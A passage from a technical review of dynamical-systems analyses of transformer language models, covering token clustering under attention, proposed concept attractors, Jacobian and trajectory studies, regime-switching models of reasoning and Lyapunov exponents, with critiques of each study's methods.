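The merging can be very slow when β is large. Suppose the tokens lie on a circle in two equally large groups, separated by an angle δ. According to the equation above, each group moves towards the other at speed sin δ / (1 + exp(β(1 − cos δ))). If the groups start at right angles and β = 1, each token initially has 27 per cent of its attention weight on the other group, and the groups come within about 6 degrees of each other after 3.5 units of time. With the same start and β = 10, the initial weight is less than 0.005 per cent, and the same approach takes about 1,100 units. At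 β = 20, it takes about 12 million. If one layer counts as one unit of time, the groups would merge within a few layers at β = 1, but at β = 10 or 20 they would still be separate after the last layer of any existing transformer.

Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, prove that the general model has such metastable states, in which tokens stay near a configuration of several clusters for an exponentially long time. They also illustrate how the system's energy, which increases as tokens align, rises in steps over very long times. It stays flat for long stretches while the clusters persist and jumps when they merge, as the tokens move from the neighbourhood of one saddle point to the next.

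*Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) points out that the proof applies only to tokens that are already close to a clustered arrangement. Separate work shows that tokens spread almost evenly over the sphere first gather into loose clusters. The causal-masking paper studies attention as used in GPT-type models, where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The tokens again end in one cluster. With identity matrices, the first token never moves because it can attend only to itself, so the cluster forms at its position. In a simulation, 200 tokens had formed seven clusters by time 150, and these hardly moved until at least time 500. If each layer counted as one unit of time, a 100-layer transformer would stop before the tokens reached a single cluster, although large learned weights could make each layer's step bigger.

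*The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) reviews this work and shows that the speed of clustering also depends on which of the common normalisation schemes the network uses. Attention over long texts also goes through a phase transition, an abrupt change in its behaviour.

### Do tokens cluster in trained models?

The best evidence that tokens converge across layers comes from ALBERT, a text-encoding model whose 24 layers all share one set of weights. Geshkovski and colleagues gave it a paragraph from Wikipedia and calculated the cosine between every pair of tokens at each layer. More pairs had cosines near 1 as depth increased, and the clustering became stronger when they ran the same layer 48 times instead of 24. ALBERT is unusually close to the theory because it applies the same rule at every step, and this result covers only one prompt in one model.

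Farid measured how closely token vectors align in GPT-2, whose 12 layers each have their own weights, using 20 prompts. The score is the length of the average token vector after each vector is scaled to length one. It equals 1 if all the vectors point the same way and is close to 0 if many vectors point in unrelated directions. With random weights, the score rose from 0.19 to 0.80 across the layers, as the particle model predicts. In trained GPT-2, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87.

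The square of this score is the average cosine between tokens (counting each token's cosine with itself), so the random network's average cosine rose from about 0.04 to 0.64, while the trained network's was high throughout. The trained network's tokens are therefore similar, but they do not show the steady increase in similarity with depth that the particle model describes. A high score also doesn't require clusters, because a large component shared by every vector makes all the cosines high even when the remaining components carry very different information. Farid's review mentions one possible source of such a component, a few activations in trained models that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest and almost independent of the input. Subtracting the average vector before calculating cosines would show how much of the alignment the shared component explains.

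How training affects convergence is an open question. Farid cites older work which found that stacks of attention layers without the other parts of a transformer quickly reduce the tokens to almost a single direction, so those other parts could well matter. On a circle with β = 0, the particle model is identical to the Kuramoto model of synchronisation when all the oscillators have the same natural frequency. Oscillators with different natural frequencies are harder to synchronise, and Farid suggests, but has not tested, that the learned matrices and position-by-position networks might have a similar effect on tokens. *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (2026) studies the same question theoretically.

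So far, the particle model describes only idealised attention, GPT-2 with random weights and, to some extent, ALBERT. It would be a mistake to use it to predict token positions at a given layer of an ordinary trained model.

### Prompts about the same subject

The second claim concerns how the vectors of different prompts compare. Chytas and Singh, in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, propose that a model's layers act as an iterated function system. This is a finite set of maps, each a contraction, meaning it brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor. Each step applies every map to the current set of points and combines the results into a new set. Repeating this step from any starting set approaches the same limiting set, called the system's attractor.

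For example, repeatedly applying the two maps x/3 and x/3 + 2/3 to the interval from 0 to 1 produces two intervals of length 1/3, then four of length 1/9, then eight of length 1/27. The limit is the Cantor set, a fractal made of separate points. With only one map, the limit is a single fixed point. Repeatedly applying x/2 + 1 to 10, for instance, gives 6, 4, 3 and 2.5, approaching 2.

Chytas and Singh suggest that each concept has its own attractor, and that prompts about the concept move toward it as they pass through the layers. Their main evidence comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. They used 28 prompts, seven for each of four fictional worlds (*Harry Potter*, *The Lord of the Rings*, Narnia and *Star Wars*). The prompts shared almost no keywords, yet their vectors formed four groups, most clearly at layer 24. For other subjects, the groups were clearest at layer 18 (literature),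 layer 19 (programming languages) and layer 27 (natural languages). The researchers also saw groups in Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

To see what a group has in common, Chytas and Singh averaged its vectors and passed the average through the model's final layer, which scores tokens. The top tokens for *Harry Potter* included "Hogwarts" and the pound sign, and those for *The Lord of the Rings* included "Auckland", although some of these tokens appeared nowhere in the prompts. Larger groups contained smaller ones. For example, Python programs split into object-oriented and procedural code, and arithmetic prompts split first by number of digits and then by operation. They compare this nesting to a fractal, but they did not measure a fractal dimension.

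These results are good evidence that the model represents a prompt's subject consistently, but the evidence that its layers contract towards attractors is much weaker.

For each concept, Chytas and Singh fitted one map, Mv + t, choosing M, t and the number of repetitions so that applying the map repeatedly carried the prompts' vectors at layer 0 close to their vectors at the chosen layer. They only allowed matrices M that contract, so the fitted map has a fixed point by construction, and a good fit can't show that the layers themselves contract. At most it shows that some contraction could produce these prompts' vectors at the chosen layer. The fit is also very flexible, because M has almost 17 million entries for vectors of 4,096 numbers, while seven prompts provide fewer than 29,000 numbers to match. A better test would fit an unrestricted map to many prompts, check whether it contracts,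 and see how well it predicts new prompts and the layers in between.

Fitting each concept separately also hides the fact that every prompt goes through the same layers. If these layers brought every pair of states closer together, they would also bring Harry Potter prompts closer to Python prompts, and a long enough stack would merge all the subjects. To keep several groups apart, the layers must contract some differences and preserve or expand others, as the one-unit network with two attractors does. Chytas and Singh allow for separate groups by proposing a different system for each concept, but then something in the vectors has to determine which system applies, and contraction alone can't explain why the groups stay apart.

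Distances are also hard to interpret without a comparison. Residual-stream vectors grow longer over the layers, so the distance between two prompts should be judged relative to the vectors' length and to the distance between prompts on different subjects. Cos similarity removes the effect of length, but the GPT-2 measurements show that it can be high for unrelated tokens too. Chytas and Singh compare subjects using a separation score, which is the average distance between the groups' averages minus the average distance of the prompts from their own group's average. They choose the layer where this score is highest. However, the score can rise without any contraction. If the distances within groups doubled from 1 to 2 while those between groups grew from 1 to 6, the score would rise from 0 to 4 even though every distance had increased. Choosing the layer after seeing the scores also makes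 the groups look more distinct than they would at a layer fixed in advance, unless the researchers check the choice on new prompts.

The remaining evidence consists of averages and plots. The paper estimates each attractor as an average of prompt vectors, but any set of vectors has an average, whether or not anything moves towards it. Averaging also keeps what the prompts share and cancels much of what differs, which may be enough to produce tokens such as "Hogwarts". The plots use t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points on a page so that close neighbours stay close. It often exaggerates the gaps between groups and does not preserve how spread out each group is, so a tight cluster in the plot may not be tight in the model.

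Mixing two English datasets with different styles produced two English groups instead of one. The average used to steer a model toward a "concept" can therefore depend on the kind of text a researcher collects. Chytas and Singh report that adding or subtracting these averages changes a model's output, but this can work whether or not the averages are attractors. The groups are attractor-like, but showing that they are attractors would require displacing a prompt's state and finding that it returns.

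### Displacing the residual stream

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) ran this type of experiment in *Transformer Dynamics*, although not on concepts. They recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of 1,000 short Wikipedia passages, twice in each of the 32 layers. They then projected these vectors onto the first two principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most, and found that all the passages followed a similar curved path through the layers.

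The researchers then ran the model on the prompt "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." At a chosen layer they replaced the state with a point from a grid, usually ten by ten, on the two-dimensional plane, which they call "teleporting" the state. They tracked it through the next layers.

Their two accounts of the outcome differ:

| Layer of displacement | Preprint | Conference abstract |
|---|---|---|
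| 0 | Often ended far from the normal path | Pulled back towards the original state |
| 7 | Recovered fairly well | Pulled back towards the original state |
| 15 and 23 | Recovered fairly well | Later layers: moved systematically, but not back |
| 31 | Ended even further away | Later layers: moved systematically, but not back |

The preprint's abstract and discussion place the self-correction in the lower layers, which doesn't fit its description of layer 0. In the conference abstract, Fernando and Guitchounts call the result preliminary. Only the return from layer 7 appears in both accounts. The failure to return from layer 31 is weak evidence, because that is the last layer, which leaves hardly any time to recover.

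The method also makes the other results hard to interpret. A point on the plane determines only two of the new vector's 4,096 coordinates, and the rest come from the average over all passages. Each displacement therefore erased most of what the vector contained about the prompt, and a return within the plane doesn't show that this information came back. The model can also rebuild part of a damaged vector by attending to other positions that still hold the original text. This would make the model robust, but the vector would be returning because of input from those positions. Fernando and Guitchounts suggest adding noise or swapping vectors between texts as more realistic disturbances. Small displacements on many prompts, with distances measured in all 4,096 dimensions, would be a fairer test of whether the path attracts nearby states.

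The same preprint describes "unstable periodic orbits" in individual coordinates of the residual stream. When the researchers plotted each coordinate's value against its change from layer to layer, the curve made about 10.7 turns on average, compared with about zero after they shuffled the layers. But any quantity that repeatedly rises and falls traces loops in such a plot. A periodic orbit must return to the same complete state under the same rule, whereas Llama's complete state doesn't repeat and each layer applies a different rule.

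### How each layer transforms a small change

The Jacobian gives a more direct test of contraction, because it describes what a layer does to a small change in any direction. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computed it for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, at 1,000 states per layer. It also computed the Jacobian for OLMo before training and partway through training.

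The researchers found that early layers move a change in their input into new directions, which they describe as rotation, while late layers leave it in more or less the same directions. For each layer, they measured how much the 64 input directions it stretches most overlap with the 64 output directions in which the results appear. The overlap is 1 for a symmetric matrix, which stretches or shrinks along fixed directions, and about 0.016 for unrelated directions. In Llama, it rose from about 0.04 at layer 2 to about 0.70 at layer 29.

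Rotation in this sense includes more than turning in a circle. The two-coordinate system in which a disturbance grows before it shrinks also has a very low overlap, because it turns a change in one coordinate mostly into a change in the other, yet both its eigenvalues are real. The paper also cites the fact that about 98 per cent of the layers' eigenvalues are complex as a sign of rotation at every depth. However, almost 99 per cent would be expected to be complex in a matrix of the same size filled with random numbers from a bell curve (all but about 51 of 4,096), so the overlap is the more informative measurement.

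The late layers are nearly symmetric mostly because the skip connection carries each layer's input forward unchanged. A layer's Jacobian is I + R, where the identity I represents the skip connection and R represents everything the layer computes. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed I, the overlap stayed below about 0.20 at every layer. The size of R relative to the whole Jacobian fell from 0.96 to 0.52 over the depth of the network. Late layers therefore pass on more of their input, and their symmetry is not evidence that the state is settling into an attractor. Before training, OLMo's middle and late layers were almost perfectly symmetric, with overlaps of 0.95 and 0.98. Training reduced these to 0.65 and 0.86.

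These Jacobians also show that some layers with concept attractors do not bring all states closer together. A contraction can't have an eigenvalue outside the unit circle, but in layers 5 to 19 of Llama, 17 to 30 per cent of the average Jacobian's eigenvalues lie outside it, and every layer has some. This range includes the layers where Chytas and Singh found their groups for literature and programming. These layers may still shrink the differences between prompts on one subject. Farid also finds that training makes the layers of two small models stretch small changes more.

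Multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers gives the effect of an early change on the final state. Fernando and Guitchounts summarise the product by its effective rank, which estimates how many directions contribute substantially to the output. In Llama, the effective rank falls from about 436 for the last layer alone to 6.7 for the whole stack. They conclude that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions "survive end-to-end". In OLMo, the effective rank falls from about 326 before training to about 42 after.

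A low effective rank doesn't imply convergence, because it doesn't require anything to shrink. A map that stretches one direction a hundredfold and leaves the other 4,095 unchanged has an effective rank of only about 20. The paper's tests suggest that the product of Jacobians strongly amplifies some directions. Removing the part of each Jacobian that feeds changes from one direction into another, while keeping the eigenvalues the same, raised Llama's effective rank from 7.1 to 45.4 and reduced the overall size of the product by several orders of magnitude. Two states that differ along an amplified direction would move apart, even though the product has a low effective rank.

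For all of these Jacobians, the researchers passed each last-token vector through the layer without the rest of its text, so attention had no other tokens to draw on. The results therefore can't show whether tokens attract one another, and they leave out any correction from the surrounding text. For steering, they suggest that an early push along one of the few amplified directions should change the final state far more than an equally large push along most others. Confirming this in ordinary use would require making both pushes in a full prompt and comparing the text the model then generates.

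## Clustering and modelling hidden-state trajectories

Some researchers record the whole path of a hidden state, through the layers or from one sentence to the next, instead of calculating Jacobians layer by layer. They then look for patterns across many paths. If the paths fell into a few groups or followed a simple rule, researchers might be able to use the pattern to detect early that an answer is going wrong. Simple rules describe the average path well, but they treat much of what distinguishes one text from another as noise.

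### From hidden states to clusters

In most studies, the researcher runs a model on many prompts and saves the hidden state of one token at every layer, or of many tokens at one layer. The researcher usually reduces these states to a few principal components, then chooses a distance between trajectories, groups those that lie close together, and fits a rule that predicts the next state from the present one. A common grouping method, k-means, places k centres, assigns each item to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps, so it returns k groups even when the data have no distinct clusters.

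The choice of distance can change the groups completely. Cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two states, ignores their magnitudes. Researchers usually apply it to states at matching steps. Dynamic time warping can align trajectories that follow similar paths at different speeds. It pairs their points in order, can match one point with several, and uses the pairing with the smallest total distance. The discrete Fréchet distance allows the same pairings but uses the one whose largest distance between paired points is smallest.

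Take four invented trajectories with four steps in two dimensions:

- A: (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1)
- B: (3, 0), (3, 0), (0, 3), (0, 3)
- C: (1, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1)
- D: (3, 0), (3, 0), (3, 0), (0, 3)

All four trajectories turn from the first axis to the second. A and B turn at the third step, C and D at the fourth, and the states of B and D are three times as long as those of A and C. Cosine distance groups A with B and C with D, because here it depends only on when the trajectories turn. The other two distances group A with C and B with D, because they penalize the difference in the length of the states but not the delay. A fifth trajectory, E, is the same as A except for an excursion to (0, 6) at the third step.

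| Compared with A | Average cosine distance | Dynamic time warping | Fréchet |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: longer states | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| C: later turn | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| D: longer states, later turn | 0.25 | 9.2 | 2 |
| E: one excursion | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Dynamic time warping puts E closer to A than B is, while the Fréchet distance puts B closer. Dropping the second coordinate to simplify the data makes E identical to A under every distance. None of these results is wrong, but a study of when a model settles on an answer should not use a distance that ignores timing.

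Real trajectories show the same problem. When Jaca and colleagues compared one pair of hidden-state trajectories under several distances, some distances jumped at the first differing token and others rose gradually. Distances between single hidden states were also noisy and corresponded poorly to differences in meaning. They therefore compared windows of 16 tokens, or used sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes to summarise each sentence.

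### The average path through the layers

In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024) cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of 50-token chunks and ran them through a version of GPT-2 with 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. They saved the last token's vector after each layer, giving one trajectory per chunk. The trajectories clustered tightly around a common path.

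To estimate how many dimensions affect the model's predictions, the researchers kept only the first K principal directions after each layer and compared the resulting next-token probabilities with the original ones. At K = 256, the difference was about 10 per cent of the difference between unrelated inputs. The principal directions rotate slightly from layer to layer, so no single set of 256 works for every layer. The researchers conclude that the paths follow a curved surface, or manifold, of about 256 dimensions.

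They then proposed a rule that predicts a state τ layers ahead:

x(t+τ) = R(t+τ) Λ R(t)ᵀ x(t) + w

R(t)ᵀ expresses the state in the bundle's principal directions at layer t. Λ stretches each coordinate by the ratio of the bundle's spread at the two layers, and R(t+τ) rotates the result into the later layer's principal directions. The last term, w, is Gaussian noise whose variance grows by about 20 per cent per layer. GPT-2 has no randomness between its layers, so w represents the linear rule's error on a particular text.

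As evidence for the rule, Sarfati and colleagues report that a linear classifier could barely distinguish predicted states from true ones, with an accuracy of 46 to 61 per cent, where guessing gives 50. But the rule takes R and Λ from the bundles at both layers, so the predicted cloud would have almost the same spread as the true cloud in every direction even if the rule put individual texts in the wrong places. The variance of the errors is more informative. It depended only on the layer of arrival, so a prediction from the previous layer was no more accurate than one from ten layers earlier. In ordinary random motion, the uncertainty would start near zero and grow with each step.

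Sarfati and colleagues also ran two controls. Chunks of random tokens followed a path close to that of real text, although a linear classifier could separate the two at every layer. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the paths were straight and nearly parallel, and the noise no longer fitted the formula. Training therefore creates the common path, but even meaningless text roughly follows it. They suggest that a text's meaning lies in how it deviates from the path. If so, the rule mainly describes what all texts share, which is the least useful part for steering. The rule also fitted Llama 2 7B, but in Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models it failed at the last layer.

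*Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) similarly reports that reasoning trajectories "collapse onto low-dimensional manifolds" in every model it examined. *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) sets the condition that the leading principal components should explain more than 85 per cent of the variance.

Random motion can produce similar figures. For one long random walk in a space with very many dimensions, the k-th principal component explains about 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first component explains about 61 per cent, the second 15 per cent, and the first four together about 87 per cent. A single random walk can thus pass the 85 per cent test with four components, and plotting it on the first two gives a smooth curve that looks organised. Researchers could check for this by repeating the analysis on random walks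 with the same number and size of steps and comparing the results.

### What the noise contains

In *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, a single-author preprint, Quemy (2026) tested rules of this kind on tokens not used to fit them. The tests used two small models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. For each token in the vocabulary, such as "dog", Quemy averaged the hidden states at each layer over all positions where that token comes next. This gave 25,268 average trajectories for the smaller model.

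Quemy reduced the states from 768 dimensions to 16, then compared a linear rule with a quadratic one, which also uses products of coordinates. The quadratic rule predicted better at all 12 layer transitions, explaining a median of 83 per cent of the variance in the steps, compared with 69 per cent for the linear rule. This does not by itself show that the layers act nonlinearly on the average trajectories. When Quemy built an artificial flow that was exactly linear in all 768 dimensions and reduced it to the same 16, the quadratic rule again predicted better every time, with a margin 88 per cent as large as the original.

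A projection can make linear dynamics look nonlinear when the data are curved. Suppose that y = x² in every recorded state and that each step adds y to x. This rule is linear in x and y, but someone who sees only x will see it become x + x². In the full 768 dimensions, only about 3 per cent of the step in an averaged trajectory was nonlinear. The figure was 17 per cent for individual states, which keep the effects of context that averaging mostly removes.

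Quemy also used the fitted rule to simulate whole trajectories, adding fresh random noise at each layer. In the middle of the network, the simulated tokens had only about half the spread of the real ones. When each simulated token instead reused the errors of one real token throughout, the spread was 93 to 119 per cent of the real value at every layer except the last. The errors are therefore not independent from layer to layer. Quemy attributes this to persistent information in the errors about which token comes next, which agrees with the suggestion that meaning lies in the deviations.

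### Switching between regimes

A single rule may also fail because a model behaves differently at different stages of its reasoning. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, allow for this by switching randomly between several rules. They ran eight models on standard question sets and recorded the final-layer vector at the end of each sentence of reasoning, which gave about 40,000 sentence-to-sentence steps. They kept 40 principal components, which explained about half of the variance.

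One linear rule for all steps explained about 51 per cent of the variance in the next state. The sizes of its errors had several peaks, so Carson and Reisizadeh fitted a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the errors. Statistical criteria that weigh accuracy against the number of parameters favoured four components, which they call regimes. The resulting model is

h(t+1) = h(t) + V(M_z Vᵀh(t) + b_z) + noise

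where V contains the 40 directions and z is the current regime. Each regime has its own matrix M, constant push b and noise level, and a table gives the probability of switching from each regime to each other one.

On new trajectories, this model explained 68 per cent of the variance according to the main text, but 74 per cent in a table of comparisons. In that table, a version with one regime explained 58 per cent, and a version in which each regime only adds a constant push explained 35 per cent. The gain from switching between regimes may be partly artificial. Carson and Reisizadeh estimate the regimes by forward-backward inference, which, as described in their appendix, uses the whole sequence, including later states. If they used these estimates in the test, the regime at each step depended partly on the state the model was supposed to predict.

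The rule also changes from model to model. A rule fitted to Llama-2-70B on school mathematics problems explained 73 per cent of the variance on the same task and 65 per cent on a set of common-sense questions. When applied to Mistral-7B, it explained 48 and 37 per cent on those two tasks.

Carson and Reisizadeh interpret the regimes as phases such as breaking down a problem, putting together an answer, or getting stuck in a failure loop. But a Gaussian mixture may also need several components to describe a single cloud with many extreme values. The paper also compares the regimes to a particle in a landscape with two valleys, which stays in one for a long time before crossing to the other. The particle's positions form clusters, whereas the regimes come from clusters of prediction errors. The paper does not show that a state returns to its regime after a disturbance.

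### Predicting failures

The same paper uses the model to predict when misleading prompts will make a language model accept a false claim. The data consisted of about 3,000 reasoning texts from Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B, each about 50 sentences long, on subjects such as vaccination and conspiracy theories. Some had misleading prompts inserted. At each sentence, the researchers asked the language model whether the claim was true and turned its probabilities into a belief score between 0 and 1.

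| Method | Accuracy, Llama-2-70B | Accuracy, Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear rule | 55% | 52% |
| Recurrent network (GRU) | 68% | 65% |
| Three switching regimes | 88% | 85% |

The accuracy is for predicting whether the final score would exceed 0.5. The comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, a linear probe, which is a classifier trained on the hidden state at one sentence. Scores tended either to stay near 0 or to jump close to 1, so a single state after the jump might be enough to predict the outcome. Even knowing only which texts contained misleading prompts could be enough to predict many outcomes correctly.

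A fair test would train one classifier on the state at a given sentence and another on all states up to that sentence, then compare their accuracy on new subjects. The difference would be the trajectory's contribution. It could be small, because attention already allows the state at one sentence to include information from all earlier ones. Without this test, the 88 per cent is evidence that hidden states predict the failure, but not that the shape of the trajectory matters.

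### Recurrence plots

Clustering shows which regions a trajectory visits but not whether it repeats a route, which a recurrence plot can show. The plot is a grid with time on both axes and a mark wherever the states at two times are closer than a chosen threshold. If the states are A B C D A B C E, the plot has marks for steps 1 and 5, 2 and 6, and 3 and 7. These form a diagonal line because the second visit follows the first step by step. The sequence A B C D C B A E also has three recurrences, but no two of them lie on such a diagonal, because the trajectory returns through the states in reverse order.

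A standard measure is the share of recurrent points that lie on diagonal lines of at least two points. It is 100 per cent for the first sequence and zero for the second. Periodic motion produces long, unbroken diagonals, while chaotic motion produces many short ones because nearby paths stay together for a while and then separate.

Jaca and colleagues made recurrence plots for a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, choosing thresholds so that 3 or 5 per cent of all pairs of states counted as recurrent. The plots for the first layer showed mostly isolated points. Those for deeper layers showed many short diagonals, and blocks where the states stayed in one region. The model often changed subject where a block ended. The researchers regard the short diagonals as consistent with chaos, but they judged the plots by eye.

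Some diagonals appear by chance. If 3 per cent of pairs are recurrent and the points are unrelated, about 6 per cent of recurrent points will have a neighbour on the same diagonal. The share is higher when successive states resemble each other, as they do in deep layers. A repeated phrase in the text can also produce a diagonal. Jaca and colleagues traced grid-like patterns to numbered lists and other regular formats. A recurrence plot of the words alone would show how much of the structure comes from the text.

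### Koopman methods

Linear rules make it easy to predict many steps ahead by multiplying matrices. Koopman methods extend this to nonlinear systems by tracking functions of the state along with the state itself. Suppose that at each step x halves and y becomes 0.9y + x². The rule is nonlinear in x and y, but x² shrinks to a quarter of its value at each step, so x, y and x² together follow an exactly linear rule.

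If x starts at 1 and y at 0, y is about 1.10 after three steps. If a push first raises x to 2, x² is four times as large and y reaches 4.39. The three-quantity rule predicts this correctly. A linear rule for x and y alone can't, because doubling x would only double y.

Dynamic mode decomposition estimates a linear rule from many pairs of successive states by finding the matrix A for which Ah(t) comes closest to h(t+1) on average. An extended version also includes chosen functions of the state, such as squares and products. For most nonlinear systems the result is still an approximation, because no finite list of functions gives an exact rule. A transformer requires a separate matrix for each layer. Quemy's linear rule is essentially the basic method with a constant added. The quadratic rule uses the same extra functions as the extended version, but it does not predict their values at the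 next layer.

A fitted rule would be useful for steering only if it could predict the effect of an intervention several layers later. Neither Quemy nor Sarfati and colleagues tested this, and success on ordinary text does not guarantee it. If two coordinates are equal in every recorded state, we can't tell from the data which of them affects the next state, so a push that changes only one may have a large effect or none. Carson and Reisizadeh simulated misleading prompts as displacements of the state, but they estimated the displacements from texts that already contained such prompts.

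Some evidence suggests that small pushes might work. In the model Jaca and colleagues studied, the effect of a tiny disturbance in the middle layers was almost exactly proportional to its initial size. But this proportionality holds around one particular prompt, and a matrix fitted to many texts has to average over prompts that may respond differently. Practical steering also often uses much larger pushes.

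### When clusters might be basins

Clusters of states may reflect the subject of the text or the position in it rather than a way of reasoning. For example, first sentences may form one cluster because they restate the question. To test for position, a researcher can swap states between trajectories at the same step. This preserves position effects but breaks up the individual paths, so any cluster of whole paths that survives is probably due to position. To test for subject, the researcher can check whether the clusters help predict the next state on new subjects. Real clusters should also survive small changes in k and reappear in separate halves of the data.

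*Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models* requires clusters to have a higher silhouette score, which compares each item's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster, than a permuted baseline. How strict this test is depends on what the researcher permutes. K-means will pass even on a single round cloud if only the cluster labels are permuted, and one long, thin cloud can pass if each coordinate is permuted separately. The paper describes its attractors as constructs "inferred from trajectory behavior" rather than implied by the model's weights.

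Clusters that pass all these tests may still not be basins of attraction. If a state moves randomly in a fixed landscape of valleys, with no circulating currents, its average step a(x) equals D∇log p(x), where p is the density of states and D is a positive-definite matrix describing the noise. The average step therefore points towards higher density, at an angle of less than 90 degrees to the direction of steepest increase.

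Quemy tested this prediction. In simulated systems built to follow the equation, the angle was below 90 degrees for every token. In Pythia-160M it was below 90 degrees for 48 per cent of tokens, compared with 49 per cent after pairing each step with another token's density direction. Without averaging, individual states also showed almost no alignment. Tokens that started in sparse regions mostly stayed in sparse regions through all the layers.

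The test can't exclude every kind of attraction, because the cloud of states keeps changing shape. But it showed no general drift towards dense regions in these models. Someone who pushes a state part of the way towards a cluster therefore can't assume that the remaining layers will move it to the centre.

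## Lyapunov exponents and the growth of small changes

A change to a hidden state can grow, fade or change direction as the model continues to run. Each Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate per step at which a very small change grows (if the exponent is positive) or shrinks (if it is negative). Chaotic motion, which stays bounded but never repeats, requires at least one positive exponent.

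Several papers describe language models as chaotic, and their measurements do show that some small changes grow a great deal within one pass through the layers. Growth from one token to the next works differently because the model selects a single token at each step.

### The exponent and its finite-time form

Suppose a system passes through the states u(0), u(1), u(2) and so on, and J(t) is the Jacobian of the update at u(t). A tiny change d in the starting state becomes J(0)d after one step and J(1)J(0)d after two. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent over K steps is

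Λ(K) = (1/K) ln σ(J(K−1) ⋯ J(1)J(0))

where σ is the largest singular value of the multiplied Jacobians, the factor by which they lengthen the direction they stretch most. The largest Lyapunov exponent is the value that Λ(K) approaches as K goes to infinity.

With an exponent of 0.1 per step, a change of one millionth grows to one after about 138 steps. Making the initial change a thousand times smaller delays this by only 69 steps. This is why weather forecasts have a limited horizon, however accurate the initial measurements are.

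A finite-time exponent can have the opposite sign to its long-run limit. The one-unit network h → tanh(2h) has two stable fixed points and no chaos. When h starts at 0.001, the exponent is 0.69 over five steps, 0.59 over ten and −0.55 over twenty, and it eventually approaches −1.8. Small changes grow at first because the state starts close to the boundary between the two basins.

In the two-coordinate system where a disturbance grows before it shrinks, the exponent stays positive for the first seven steps, although it eventually approaches −0.69. A six-layer transformer with similar behavior would end before the exponent turned negative, so a positive exponent over the layers doesn't imply chaos.

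### Computing the whole spectrum

A system whose state contains n numbers has n Lyapunov exponents, which together form its Lyapunov spectrum. Computing them from the singular values of the product of all the Jacobians works only for short runs. If one direction doubles at every step and another halves, the ratio of their growth factors exceeds 10¹⁵ after 25 steps. This is close to the limit of double-precision arithmetic, and rounding errors make the smaller factor unreliable.

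The QR method avoids this by correcting the directions as it goes:

1. Start with a set of perpendicular vectors of length one, the columns of a matrix Q.
2. Multiply them by the next Jacobian. They change length, and all of them lean towards the fastest-growing direction.
3. Write the result as Q′R, where the columns of Q′ are again perpendicular and of length one, and R has only zeros below its diagonal.
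4. Record the logarithms of the absolute values on R's diagonal, then repeat from step 2 with Q′.

The average of the logarithms recorded for the first vector is the largest exponent, the average for the second vector is the next largest, and so on. This works because the first vector can turn freely towards the fastest-growing direction, while step 3 removes from each later vector any part that lies along the earlier ones. Researchers usually discard the first part of the run, during which the vectors are still turning.

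The spectrum also gives an estimate of an attractor's dimension. The sum of the first two exponents is the rate at which small areas grow, and the sum of the first three is the rate for volumes. If the exponents are 0.2, −0.1 and −0.5, areas grow at a rate of 0.1 but volumes shrink at a rate of 0.4, so the attractor's dimension should lie between two and three. The Kaplan–Yorke formula interpolates between these to give 2 + 0.1/0.5 = 2.2. A network with thousands of units can have an attractor of much lower dimension if most of its exponents are strongly negative.

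### Memory and gradients in recurrent networks

In a recurrent network that processes text, the exponents depend on the text as well as on the weights, because each word changes the Jacobian. Near a fixed point, a direction with a memory time of τ steps has an exponent of −1/τ. The line attractor in the sentiment LSTM has a memory time of about 1,000 tokens, so it corresponds to an exponent of about −0.001 per token. The next two directions have exponents of about −0.01.

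Lyapunov exponents also affect training. Backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how each weight contributed to an error, sends the error signal back through the transposes of the same Jacobians, which have the same singular values. With a largest exponent of 0.1, the signal can grow about 22,000-fold over 100 steps, and with −0.1 it shrinks by roughly that factor or more. These are the exploding and vanishing gradients that Pascanu and colleagues analysed. A network that has to learn from distant words therefore needs some exponents close to zero.

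For simple state-space models, the exponents follow from the weights. In h(t) = Ah(t−1) + Bx(t), the difference between two states that receive the same input is multiplied by A at each step, so each exponent is the logarithm of the absolute value of one of A's eigenvalues. In Mamba, each number in the state is multiplied by exp(−aΔ(t)) at each token, where a is a positive weight and Δ(t) is a positive quantity that depends on the current input. For a given sequence of tokens, the exponent is −a times the average of Δ, so it is always negative. With a = 1 and an average Δ of 0.01, the memory time is 100 tokens.

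When the text is fixed, stacked layers also have negative Lyapunov exponents, so small differences shrink over time. This is not guaranteed during generation, because a small difference could change a token and, through it, all later input.

### The edge of chaos in random networks

Researchers first used this kind of analysis on deep networks to choose their weights before training. Farid traces the work to Poole and colleagues (2016), who studied wide networks with random weights and found a transition between an ordered and a chaotic phase. The two phases depend on

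χ = σ² E[φ′(z)²]

where σ² is the variance of the weights multiplied by the number of inputs to each unit, φ′ is the slope of the function each unit applies, z is a typical input to a unit once its variance has settled, and E is the average over such inputs. Each layer multiplies the squared distance between two almost identical inputs by about χ. If χ is 0.9, the squared distance falls to 0.5 per cent of its initial value after 50 layers. If χ is 1.1, it grows 117-fold.

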